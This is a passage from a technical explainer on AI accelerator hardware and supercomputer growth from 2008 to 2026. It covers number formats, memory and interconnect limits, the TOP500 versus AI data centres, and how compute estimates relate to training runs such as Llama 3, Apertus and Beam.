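Actual speeds rise less than the table suggests because they also depend on how quickly numbers reach the multipliers. The A100's TF32 format has the range of FP32 and the precision of FP16. It needs the same size of multiplier as FP16 but runs at half the speed, 156 teraflop/s against 312. BF16 needs a multiplier only about half as large as FP16's but runs at the same speed as FP16. These speeds match the space each number takes up in memory, which is 32 bits for TF32 and 16 for the other two. Wires that deliver one 32-bit number per clock cycle can deliver two 16-bit numbers, however small the multipliers are.

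The adders don't shrink in proportion to the inputs either, because a matrix unit that multiplies 16-bit numbers usually adds the products in FP32. A running total kept in 16 bits would eventually stop growing. In BF16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding more ones, one at a time, would leave the total at 256.

A chip's speed usually doubles each time the number format halves in length. To get more speed than this from one format, a designer has to give it extra silicon. IBM did this for FP64 when it prepared the Cell for Roadrunner. By IBM's figures, the clock rate and single-precision speed stayed about the same as on the earlier chip. Nvidia has recently given the extra silicon to shorter formats instead.

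### Six chips, 2008 to 2026

The table gives each chip's peak in teraflop/s, without counting skipped zeros.

| Chip | FP64 | 16-bit | Shortest format listed | Memory bandwidth, terabytes/s | Power, watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerXCell 8i (2008) | 0.10 | none | 0.20 (FP32) | 0.026 | under 192 |
| V100 (2017) | 7.8 | 125 | 125 (FP16) | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 624 (8-bit integers) | 2.0 | 400 |
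| H100 (2022) | 67 | 989 | 1,979 (FP8) | 3.35 | 700 |
| Blackwell, GB200 version (2024) | 40 | 2,500 | 10,000 (FP4) | 8 | 1,200 |
| Rubin (2026) | 33 | 4,000 | 35,000 (FP4) | 19.2 | 1,800 |

The Cell's figures come from *IBM announces PowerXCell 8i, QS22 blade server* (Bender, 2008) and a Roadrunner tutorial on SlideShare. The Cell's power figure is an upper limit because it is Roadrunner's total power, including the Opterons and the network, divided by the machine's 12,240 Cell chips. The other rows use Nvidia's specifications, from Nvidia (2019) for the V100, Nvidia (2021) for the A100, Nvidia's product page for the H100 and Nvidia (2026) for Blackwell. The H100 page lists 16-bit and FP8 speeds with sparsity, so the table halves them.

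Rubin is the newest of the six, and its figures are less settled. Nvidia's data sheet of June 2026, marked preliminary, listed 22 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. By October, when the Rubin rack was on sale, Nvidia had lowered the figure to 19.2 on its product page. Neither document gives a power limit for the chip. The 1,800 watts in the table is what Nvidia assumed when it projected the speed of a four-GPU server. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, by the GPU rental company CUDO Compute, lists 2,300. Nvidia also plans for 40,000 Rubin GPUs on a 100-megawatt site, which allows 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the site's other power use. If each GPU drew 2,300 watts, only 200 would be left for ordinary processors, networking and cooling, so chips on such a site probably draw less than 2,300.

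From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold and power use rose sixfold. Part of the gain in speed came from better use of transistors. The A100 has 54 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, and 16-bit speed per transistor doubled between the two chips. It has hardly changed since, at 12.4 teraflop/s per billion transistors for the H100, 12.0 for Blackwell, which has 208 billion transistors, and 11.9 for Rubin, which has 336 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Nvidia added transistors partly by using more silicon. Blackwell and Rubin GPUs each have two dies (separate pieces of silicon). Each Blackwell die is about as large as a chip-printing machine can expose at once, and a link of 10 terabytes a second connects the two.

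Efficiency follows a similar pattern. In 16-bit arithmetic, it rose from 0.42 teraflop/s per watt on the V100 to 2.1 on Blackwell, but only to about 2.2 on Rubin, even using the lower estimate of Rubin's power draw. In FP4, Rubin delivers 2.3 times as much per watt as Blackwell, so nearly all of its efficiency gain depends on short number formats.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the 16-bit speed of the chips in leading AI machines rose 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. AI chips in general improved 1.38-fold a year in FP16, probably because the biggest machines use the best chips. Rubin's 16-bit speed is also 1.6 times Blackwell's, but that gain took about two years. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, and Nvidia could put more silicon into 16-bit arithmetic if customers wanted it.

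FP64 performance has fared worse, and the H100 is still the fastest of the six chips at it. In 2025 Nvidia sold a revised Blackwell, the B300, with almost no FP64 capability. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, finds that dense FP4 rose from 9 petaflop/s on the B200 to 14 on the B300, while FP64 fell from 37 teraflop/s to 1.2. Rubin brought FP64 back to 33 teraflop/s, and Nvidia claims it can reach 200 by emulating FP64 on the matrix units. The emulation can't be using the 8-bit integer method described earlier. Rubin performs only 250 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, less than half as many as the A100, and at 36 integer multiplications for each FP64 multiplication, that comes to about 7 teraflop/s. Presumably the emulation uses FP8 or another short floating-point format, in which Rubin is far faster.

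### How long new formats take to spread

A chip's FP4 speed does not help a developer who trains in BF16, and developers change formats slowly. For *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI searched the technical reports and published code of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 and identified the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 each spread during their first two years, reached half of new models around the third and became the default within five. If FP8 followed the same pattern, it would be standard by about 2028, six years after the H100 offered it. Four-bit training might follow, but it is still difficult to keep a training run stable at such low precision.

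A language model did the classifying and made 8 mistakes on the 194 cases that Epoch AI checked by hand, so the labels are fairly reliable. The missing models are a bigger problem, because early adopters of a format tended to be among the most compute-intensive models of their year, and developers have been publishing less about how they train such models. The largest companies may well be further ahead than the data show.

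The delay matters for claims about new hardware. Nvidia projects that Rubin will train a very large model with a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell. Rubin's peak speed is 3.5 times Blackwell's in FP8 and FP4, so the projection is optimistic but plausible, since better memory and links could keep the chips busier. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin's peak is only 1.6 times Blackwell's. A developer still training in BF16 would need closer to 60,000 Rubin GPUs than 25,000 to replace 100,000 Blackwell GPUs.

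### The memory limit

An arithmetic unit can't do anything until its numbers arrive. How much this matters depends on how many operations a program performs on each byte it fetches from memory, and a simple formula gives the upper limit on speed:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

A chip's maximum speed on a program depends on how many operations the program does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Engineers call the graph of this relationship a roofline because it slopes upwards and then turns flat. For an H100 in BF16, the flat part begins at 295 operations per byte (989 teraflop/s ÷ 3.35 terabytes/s). A program that does fewer operations per byte can't reach the chip's peak speed.

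Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns each requires 2 × 8,192³ = 1.1×10^12 FLOP. The chip has to read both matrices and write a third, a total of 403 megabytes at two bytes per number. That is about 2,730 operations per byte, nine times the number needed to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The arithmetic takes at least 1.1 milliseconds and the memory traffic only 0.12, so the chip can run near its peak.

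This assumes that each number is read from memory only once, but the matrices are too big to fit on the chip, so the software calculates the result in square blocks. For a block with b rows and b columns, the chip reads b rows of one matrix and b columns of the other, and performs b/2 operations for each byte. Blocks of about 600 by 600 are big enough that memory doesn't limit an H100's speed. They have to stay in the chip's fast memory during the calculation, which is one reason designers have enlarged that memory. ALCF's slides show the main on-chip cache growing from 6 megabytes on the V100 to 40 on the A100.

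When a chatbot serves one user at a time, its speed is limited by how fast the chip can read memory. Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters of two bytes each. They take up 60 gigabytes, which fits in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. To produce one token, the chip reads every parameter and does one multiplication and one addition with it. That is one operation per byte, so the H100's memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second limits it to 3.35 teraflop/s, about a third of one per cent of its peak. Reading all the parameters takes 18 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 56 tokens a second, and a chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory bandwidth would be no faster.

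The solution is to process many tokens together. With 300 users, the chip can read a parameter once and apply it to 300 tokens, which brings the matrix arithmetic to the flat part of the roofline. Each user still waits at least 18 milliseconds per token, but the chip produces 300 times as many tokens. Training doesn't have this problem because thousands of tokens are available at once.

Memory bandwidth often limits the speed of scientific programs. In ALCF's slides, nine of these programs ran 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast on the A100 as on the older V100. The A100's matrix units raised peak FP64 speed 2.5-fold, while memory bandwidth in the version tested rose 1.7-fold. The speedups clustered around the increase in bandwidth.

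Memory bandwidth has risen about 750-fold since 2008, from the Cell to Rubin. The Cell used ordinary memory modules, whereas recent accelerators use stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires. But arithmetic in short formats has grown faster than bandwidth. To reach its FP64 peak, a Cell had to perform 32 operations for every number it fetched from memory. An H100 in BF16 needs about 590, and Rubin in FP4 about 910. The newest chips are therefore even better suited to large matrix multiplications than older ones were, but less suited to most other work.

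### Links within and between racks

The largest AI models don't fit on one chip, and the largest machines have more than 100,000 chips, which must constantly exchange results. In Nvidia's machines, a link called NVLink connects the GPUs within a rack through special switches, and a more conventional network, either InfiniBand or Ethernet, connects the racks.

Counting both directions, each Rubin GPU has 3 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth and 0.45 terabytes a second of network bandwidth between racks, a ratio of about 6.7 to 1. Blackwell's ratio was higher, at 18 to 1, because each GPU had 1.8 terabytes a second of NVLink bandwidth and usually a network connection of 400 gigabits a second each way, or 0.1 terabytes a second counting both directions.

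The roofline applies to these links as well. Rubin performs 17.5×10^15 operations a second in FP8. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to do about 900 operations for each byte it reads from memory, 12,000 for each byte it sends to another GPU in the rack and 78,000 for each byte it sends to another rack. A training program can meet all three conditions only if it keeps the parts of the calculation that exchange the most data close together.

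Faster links everywhere would make this easier, but copper wire can carry signals at such speeds for only a metre or two. Lockwood notes that one rack of 72 GPUs contains about 5,000 copper cables with a combined length of two miles, so the average cable is about 64 centimetres long. Beyond a rack or so, signals need optical fibre, with a laser and a detector for every connection, and these add cost and use power.

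The fast links between chips now connect more chips, as well as running faster. A typical H100 server links eight GPUs by NVLink, and a Blackwell or Rubin rack links 72. Nvidia has projected how fast about 32,800 Blackwell GPUs would train a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, compared with the same number of H100s. It projects that Blackwell GPUs would be three times as fast in servers of eight and four times as fast in racks of 72. The rack version has an 11 per cent higher peak, which leaves an advantage of about 20 per cent that probably comes mostly from linking more chips. These are a vendor's projections, rounded to whole numbers, so the true advantage could easily be half or double that.

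Serving a model quickly depends even more on the links between chips. An operator can spread the parameters over several chips so that each reads less for every token, but the chips then have to exchange partial results many times per token. Each exchange takes a minimum time, however little data it carries. In Epoch AI's model of the process, this delay is a critical bottleneck, and the top speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so chips with twice the bandwidth would produce tokens about 26 per cent faster.

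## How fast the largest machines have grown, 2008 to 2026

The speed of the fastest computer on the TOP500 list has grown about 1.5-fold a year since Roadrunner, measured in FP64 on HPL. Leading AI supercomputers, which are large groups of networked accelerators at one site, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, measured by theoretical peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Over ten years, 1.5-fold annual growth multiplies speed by about 58, while 2.5-fold growth multiplies it by about 9,500.

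### From one petaflop to two exaflops

The table lists some of the machines that have led the TOP500 since 2008, with their HPL scores at the time.

| List | Leader | HPL, petaflop/s | Multiple of Roadrunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | Roadrunner (US) | 1.026 | 1 |
| November 2020 | Fugaku (Japan) | 442 | 430 |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US) | 1,102 | 1,070 |
| November 2024 | El Capitan (US) | 1,742 | 1,700 |
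| November 2025 | El Capitan, measured again | 1,809 | 1,760 |
| June 2026 | LineShine (China) | 2,198 | 2,140 |

By TOP500's *November 2008* (2008) list, Jaguar had joined Roadrunner in passing a petaflop, with 1.059 petaflop/s. LineShine is about 2,140 times as fast as Roadrunner was in June 2008, so the top speed grew by a factor of 1.53 a year over 18 years, doubling every 20 months. LineShine also draws 18 times as much power as Roadrunner, so efficiency improved about 120-fold.

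Growth was faster before 2008. In June 1997, ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, became the first machine on the list to pass a teraflop. The leader's speed took 11 years to grow a thousandfold to Roadrunner's petaflop, and another 14 to grow a thousandfold again to Frontier's exaflop. It grew 1.87-fold a year from ASCI Red to Roadrunner and 1.65-fold a year from Roadrunner to Frontier. In the four years from Frontier to LineShine it doubled, which is 1.19-fold a year.

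The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* says growth across the whole list began to slow in 2008 and attributes this to the end of Dennard scaling. The timing fits, but the end of Dennard scaling doesn't explain why growth has slowed so much further since 2022.

Pilz and colleagues, citing Benhari and colleagues (2024), report that the speed of the TOP500 leader grew by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. That rate is too low for the whole period. It would mean about a 48,000-fold increase over those 29 years, but speed rose a million-fold in the 25 years from ASCI Red to Frontier. The figure is close to the rate since 2008, so it can still be used for comparison with recent AI machines.

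Frontier was the first exascale machine on the list, but it may not have been the first in the world. According to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025), China is known to have several exascale machines and no longer submits them. TOP500's *Highlights* (2025) describes Frontier as the first US system above an exaflop. Including the missing machines would change the dates in the table and possibly some of the leaders. It probably wouldn't change the long-run rate much, because even a score twice LineShine's would raise the rate only from 1.53 to 1.59.

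### The front rank of AI supercomputers

AI supercomputers have no equivalent of the TOP500, so Pilz and colleagues compiled their own record. They searched company announcements, TOP500 entries with many GPUs, and reports on well-known AI models, and found about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To qualify, a system had to sit on one campus, use chips suited to AI training, and have at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading system at the time. They calculated each system's speed, without a test, by multiplying the manufacturer's dense peak for one chip by the number of chips.

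The growth rate is estimated from the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by peak 16-bit performance when they first became operational. Their peak performance grew 2.5-fold a year (90 per cent confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The number of chips in a leading system and the speed of each chip contributed equally, each growing 1.6-fold a year.

The record itself grew more slowly, by 1.9-fold a year. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, at Oak Ridge, whose 27,648 V100 chips had a combined 16-bit peak of 3.5 exaflop/s, or 125 teraflop/s each. (A footnote in the paper gives ten times as much, which conflicts with the main text.) In March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee, with 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and a peak of about 200 exaflop/s. That is 58 times Summit's peak after a little over six years.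 Growth of 2.5-fold a year would have made it nearly 290 times.

Both rates are correct. Summit was far ahead of most other AI machines in 2019, so the rest of the top ten had to catch up before they could pass it. Pilz and colleagues also left out several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that lie well above their trend line. They have little data for those years and can't tell whether these machines were exceptional or whether they have missed others like them. The 2.5 figure therefore measures how quickly large AI clusters became common, starting from a year when there were few.

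The dataset also covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, with about half of Meta's and none of Apple's. Coverage is better for the largest systems, and includes about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs. A very large missing system could still shift the trend, and the narrow confidence interval does not account for unreported systems.

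### The largest site since 2024

Epoch AI has tracked the largest AI data centres, in H100-equivalents, through the building boom that followed. Its data begin in earnest with Colossus, now called Colossus 1, which had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. An Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached 300,000 in June 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each had the largest site at some point after that, and Meta's Prometheus site set a record of 760,000 in May 2026.

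Colossus 2, a second Memphis site, became the largest machine that summer. By then, xAI had become part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated its capacity at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) raised the estimate to 1.5 million in November. Growth from 100,000 to 1.5 million in 26 months is a doubling about every seven months.

Epoch AI got the same doubling time, equivalent to 3.3-fold growth a year, by fitting a line to ten records up to May 2026. This rate is uncertain because there are only ten records and each is an estimate. When Epoch AI's researchers randomly varied the capacities and dates within their likely errors, most of the resulting rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The 2.5-fold rate that Pilz and colleagues found is within that range, so it isn't clear that growth has sped up. Epoch AI also expects a pause,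 with no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It then expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

A site in this record may contain more than one computer. Epoch AI counts buildings with a common owner or operator as one data centre if they are less than about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. LineShine had to solve one set of equations with all its processors working together to get its rating, whereas Colossus 2 could have the same rating even if its buildings did entirely separate jobs.

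### The million-fold gain over Roadrunner

Each H100-equivalent provides 0.99 petaflop/s in BF16, so 1.5 million have a combined peak of about 1.5 zettaflop/s (1.5×10^21 FLOP/s). That is about 1.4 million times Roadrunner's 1.026 petaflop/s. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents using 8-bit performance, but each chip in Colossus 2 matches about 2.5 H100s in either format.

That calculation divides a theoretical 16-bit speed by a measured 64-bit one. Using Roadrunner's theoretical peak of 1.376 petaflop/s instead of its HPL score makes both speeds theoretical and lowers the gain to about 1.1 million-fold. Comparing both machines at 64-bit precision requires the FP64 peak of Colossus 2, which depends on its chips.

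Epoch AI reports that SpaceX's stock-market filing lists 110,000 GB200s, followed by two batches of GB300s. Together, these chips would account for the August estimate of 1.11 million H100-equivalents if the first GB300 batch had 110,000 chips and the second had 220,000. A GB200 reaches about 40 teraflop/s in FP64, but a GB300 reaches only about 1.2. With those batch sizes, the site's FP64 peak in August was 110,000 × 40 + 330,000 × 1.2 teraflop/s, or about 4.8 exaflop/s.

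| Colossus 2, August 2026 | Roadrunner | Ratio of peaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 exaflop/s in BF16 | 1.376 petaflop/s in FP64 | 800,000 |
| 1,100 exaflop/s in BF16 | 2.91 petaflop/s in FP32 | 380,000 |
| 4.8 exaflop/s in FP64 | 1.376 petaflop/s in FP64 | 3,500 |

In the same format, the largest AI site was about 3,500 times as fast as Roadrunner. The change of format supplied the other factor of about 230. (The chips that SpaceX added between August and November would raise the FP64 peak to somewhere between 5 and 11 exaflop/s, depending on the model.)

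The factor of 230 partly reflects the GB300's weak FP64 performance. If the site had the same 16-bit capacity in H100s, its FP64 peak would be about 75 exaflop/s, or 54,000 times Roadrunner's. The change of format would then account for a factor of only 15. The middle row is the fairest comparison for AI work, because Roadrunner had no 16-bit arithmetic and its users would have trained a model in FP32. The gain in that row is about 380,000-fold, if 16-bit training gives equally good results.

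### Why AI machines pulled ahead

Pilz and colleagues say AI supercomputers outgrew the TOP500's leaders because AI chips improved faster than conventional processors and companies increased their spending faster than governments did. Comparing the machines suggests that spending mattered far more up to 2025.

Summit led both the TOP500 and the ranking of AI supercomputers at the start of 2019, with an HPL score of 0.14 exaflop/s. By March 2025, El Capitan led the TOP500 and Colossus led the AI ranking. El Capitan has about 1.6 times as many accelerators as Summit, and each is nearly eight times as fast on HPL. Colossus had seven times as many as Summit, and each was about eight times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. The gain per chip was nearly the same, so Colossus's larger overall gain came from xAI buying more chips. Chips have begun to widen the gap between the two kinds of machine only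 with the newest generation, in which Nvidia cut FP64 performance.

By late 2026 the TOP500 list had almost stopped changing. TOP500 (2026) reported 27 new systems on the November list, the fewest in its history "by a wide margin", and the same top ten as in June. The combined HPL score of all 500 machines rose 4.4 per cent in six months to 19.57 exaflop/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Two new machines, South Korea's Hangang with 0.343 exaflop/s and Lux with 0.221, have a combined score equal to about two-thirds of that increase. A machine now needs 2.857 petaflop/s to make the list, nearly three times the score that put Roadrunner in first place.

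TOP500's explanation, as ITPro reported it, is that growth has moved to AI companies, whose demand has made memory and other components hard for others to get. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the industry is not short of output. The new scientific machines need much the same parts as the AI companies do. NVIDIA says that nearly nine in ten of the systems that joined the list in June 2026 used its technology, which includes networking equipment as well as GPUs.

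A shortage can't be the whole explanation, however, because turnover was falling long before the AI boom. TOP500 (2020) reported a flattening growth curve and the fewest new entries since 1993, two years before ChatGPT. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) described years of waning interest from the people who submit results. National laboratories also replace their largest machines only every few years. The Next Platform (2025) noted that the November 2024 list gained nearly three times as much capacity as the one a year later because several US laboratories had just replaced theirs. This cycle may explain some of the lull in 2026. But the drop from 45 in November 2025 to 27 is steep enough that competition for components is the most likely cause of the latest fall.

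### From public laboratories to companies

As companies bought more of the chips, their share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, according to the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60 per cent to 15 per cent, and the rest was in mixed ownership. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public systems. By March 2025 El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22 per cent of the 16-bit performance of Colossus.

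In 2019 the largest systems were general scientific instruments, and companies had few products that could repay the cost of building one. Models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, showed that large training runs could lead to products people would pay for. The revenue and investment that followed funded larger machines, which were used to train better models that attracted more users.

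The shift is probably somewhat larger than the data show, because governments tend to publish details of their machines and companies often don't. But a company that owns a machine may not be its only user, because universities and governments can rent time on it. The dataset doesn't record who does.

Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary, and most large cloud companies don't take part. The national laboratories in China and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois don't either, according to The Next Platform. Running the HPL benchmark can occupy a big machine for hours, and a company that could be training a model or serving customers has little to gain from a ranking based on FP64.

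Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the list with 0.561 exaflop/s, is an exception and gives some idea of what the list is missing. TOP500 counts both processor cores and the larger blocks of arithmetic units on each GPU as cores, so Eagle's 2,073,600 cores correspond to 1,800 servers with eight H100s each, or 14,400 H100s in total. That is less than a hundredth of the capacity of Colossus 2. At Eagle's speed per chip, matching LineShine would take about 56,000 H100s. The 200,000 chips in Colossus 1 in March 2025 would have scored nearly 8 exaflop/s if a cluster that size could run HPL as efficiently as Eagle.

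Jimmy Goodrich, a technology-policy specialist, told The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the cloud companies submitted their systems. That is plausible but hard to confirm. Large sites with H100s or GB200s could beat LineShine, but some of the biggest AI sites might do badly because the test uses FP64 arithmetic, which Google's TPUs aren't built for and the GB300 has very little capacity for.

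China's position also looks very different for the two kinds of machine. China's LineShine, the fastest computer on the TOP500, has 45,360 processors with a combined FP16 peak of about 11 exaflop/s, equivalent to about 11,000 H100s for AI work. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) reports that the November 2026 list includes 163 American systems and 18 Chinese ones. The Chinese count is of little use as a measure of capacity because Chinese institutions have been largely absent since 2023, when Beijing stopped submitting its most capable systems, according to TechSpot (2026). Pilz and colleagues, who searched for Chinese machines separately, put China's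 share of AI supercomputer performance at about 15 per cent in March 2025, compared with 75 per cent for the United States.

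## From a machine's speed to a training run

To plan a training run, a developer has to match two quantities. The first is the arithmetic that the machine can supply:

supply = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Engineers usually call it MFU, for model FLOPs utilisation. The second quantity is the arithmetic that the training needs. For an ordinary language model it is about

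demand = 6 × parameters × tokens

Setting the two equal shows how long a run will take on a given machine, or how many chips it needs to finish by a given date.

### Where the six comes from

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) takes this rule from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The prediction step takes two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition.

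Working backwards takes twice as many operations as the prediction step because it requires two calculations for each matrix. One finds how the error depends on the matrix's parameters, so that the program can adjust them. The other finds how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, which came from an earlier layer whose parameters the program must also adjust. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the prediction step, so the total is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 operations per parameter per token.

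The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the same stretch of text. The computation this step adds depends on the length of the text, and for short texts it is only a few per cent.

The rule also changes for mixture-of-experts models. In these, many of the large matrices come in alternative versions called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. The rule then counts only the parameters that each token uses. Beam, which Reflection AI released in 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters, all of which the machine must store, but uses only 23.4 billion for each token. Training it on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 23.4×10^9 × 23.8×10^12 = 3.3×10^24 FLOP. A dense model of the same total size, which uses every parameter for every token, would have needed 21 times as much.

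### Apertus on Alps

Apertus is a dense Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano, and published much more about the run than companies usually do. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report 15 trillion training tokens. By the simple rule, that takes 6 × 70×10^9 × 15×10^12 = 6.3×10^24 FLOP. Their own figure, which counts each step in the model separately, is 6.74×10^24. Attention accounts for nearly all the difference.

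The run used up to 4,096 of Alps's GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100-class GPU with an ordinary processor. At full scale, each chip processed 723 tokens a second. Each token took 4.49×10^11 FLOP, so a chip sustained 325 teraflop/s, or 33 per cent of its 16-bit peak of 989 teraflop/s.

The 4,096 chips together sustained 1.33 exaflop/s. TOP500 lists Alps in tenth place with 0.435 exaflop/s on HPL. The training run used less than half of the machine's GPUs but did three times as much arithmetic per second as the HPL test, because it used 16-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones.

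At that speed, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 59 days, or 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the roughly 6 million that Hernández-Cano and colleagues report. Their figure leaves out failures, downtime and slow running in the early months. They estimate that a team with a working setup could train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including such overheads. Over those 90 days, the chips would average 21 per cent of their peak performance.

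### Llama 3 and Beam

The formulas also work for a larger run. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.79×10^25 FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8×10^25. The run used up to 16,384 H100s at about 400 teraflop/s each. With all of them running at that speed without interruptions, training would take 67 days. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for the model, or 78 days on all 16,384 chips. If all those hours went into this run, the chips averaged 35 per cent of their peak speed.

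Beam is the newest large run with full figures. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it took 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, with an average utilisation of 18 per cent while training was running. Training that counted towards the final model took 77 per cent of the 21.9 days. With these figures and a peak of 2.25 petaflop/s per chip, the supply formula gives 3.6×10^24 FLOP. That is about 8 per cent more than the demand formula gives, a reasonable match for rounded figures.

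| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Chips | Utilisation while training | Utilisation over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 3.8×10^25 | 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | about 35% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 6.7×10^24 | 4,096 GH200s | 33% | about 21% (90-day estimate) |
| Beam (2026) | 3.3×10^24 | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | about 13% |

Smaller projects vary as well. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21 per cent and a peak of 31 per cent for a model trained mostly on A100s. The Romanian language models in *Neurograf v1* (2026), trained on four H100s, reached about 50 per cent at the middle sizes and much less at the smallest and largest.

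Utilisation can be low even when the engineering is good. Beam's developers chose a design that needs far less arithmetic for its size, so they used a smaller share of the chips' arithmetic capacity. Utilisation also depends on what engineers count. Beam's developers don't count the arithmetic for attention, which makes little difference for ordinary training but understates utilisation on long texts. When they trained the model on texts of up to 512,000 tokens, measured utilisation fell to 7.7 per cent.

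### Splitting a model among thousands of chips

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) attributes the gap between peak and actual speed to memory bandwidth, network delays and software overhead. Most of these losses grow when a model runs on many chips, as large models must. Training typically needs about 18 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program keeps a precise copy of each parameter and several running figures used to adjust it. Llama 3 405B therefore needs about 7.3 terabytes, the memory of 91 H100s, before the program processes any text.

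Meta divided the work among its 16,384 GPUs in several ways at once. Data parallelism divided the text among 128 groups of GPUs. Each group used the same model, and the groups combined their proposed adjustments to it after each step. Within a group, pipeline parallelism divided the model's layers among 16 stages, with each stage passing its results to the next. Tensor parallelism divided every matrix among the eight GPUs in each stage (128 × 16 × 8 = 16,384). For long texts, Meta added context parallelism, which gives different parts of the same text to different GPUs.

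The methods need different amounts of communication. GPUs that share a matrix have to exchange partial results in every layer, so Meta kept each set of eight inside one server, where the links are fastest. The 128 groups exchange adjustments only once per step and can do much of that exchange while they calculate, so they can use slower links between racks.

Pipelines also waste time at the start and end of each step. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece of text has passed through all the earlier ones. The backward calculation then runs from the last stage to the first, so at the end of the step the last stage finishes first and waits for the others. To shorten these gaps, the software cuts the text into many pieces and gives each stage several thin slices of the model instead of one thick slice. The ratio of idle time to working time is then

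(stages − 1) ÷ (slices per stage × pieces of text)

Llama 3 had 16 stages and, judging by its layer count, eight slices per stage. On 16,384 GPUs, each group had 16 pieces of text, so the formula gives an idle time of 15 ÷ 128, or 12 per cent. On 8,192 GPUs, there were half as many groups, so each had 32 pieces and the idle time was 6 per cent. Utilisation fell from 43 per cent on 8,192 GPUs to 41 per cent on 16,384, and the longer idle time is enough to explain the drop.

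Meta could have avoided the drop by processing more text in each step, but beyond some point the model learns less per token from larger steps. If developers keep the text per step fixed, each chip has less work as they add chips. On Alps, going from 32 GPUs to 4,096 in this way made training about 102 times as fast instead of 128 times, an efficiency of 80 per cent.

Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic. Different chips hold different experts, so at layer after layer the machine sends each token's data to the chips with the right experts and collects the results. Beam's developers kept this exchange within single racks. They used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the other eight as spares for less urgent work. At that ratio, 6,144 training GPUs would come with 768 spares that aren't included in the utilisation figures.

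Some losses come from operations other than matrix multiplication. These do little arithmetic on each number, so their speed depends on memory bandwidth, and they can delay other work. In Beam's training, one minor routine occupied so much of each GPU that it delayed network transfers. Replacing it shortened each training step by 10 per cent.

A shortage of memory can also add arithmetic. Training has to keep many intermediate results from the prediction step for the backward calculation. If they don't fit, the software can discard them and recalculate them later. Doing this for the whole model raises the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight, but only the original six count towards utilisation. The main training stages of Llama 3 and Beam avoided this recalculation.

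### Failures and restarts

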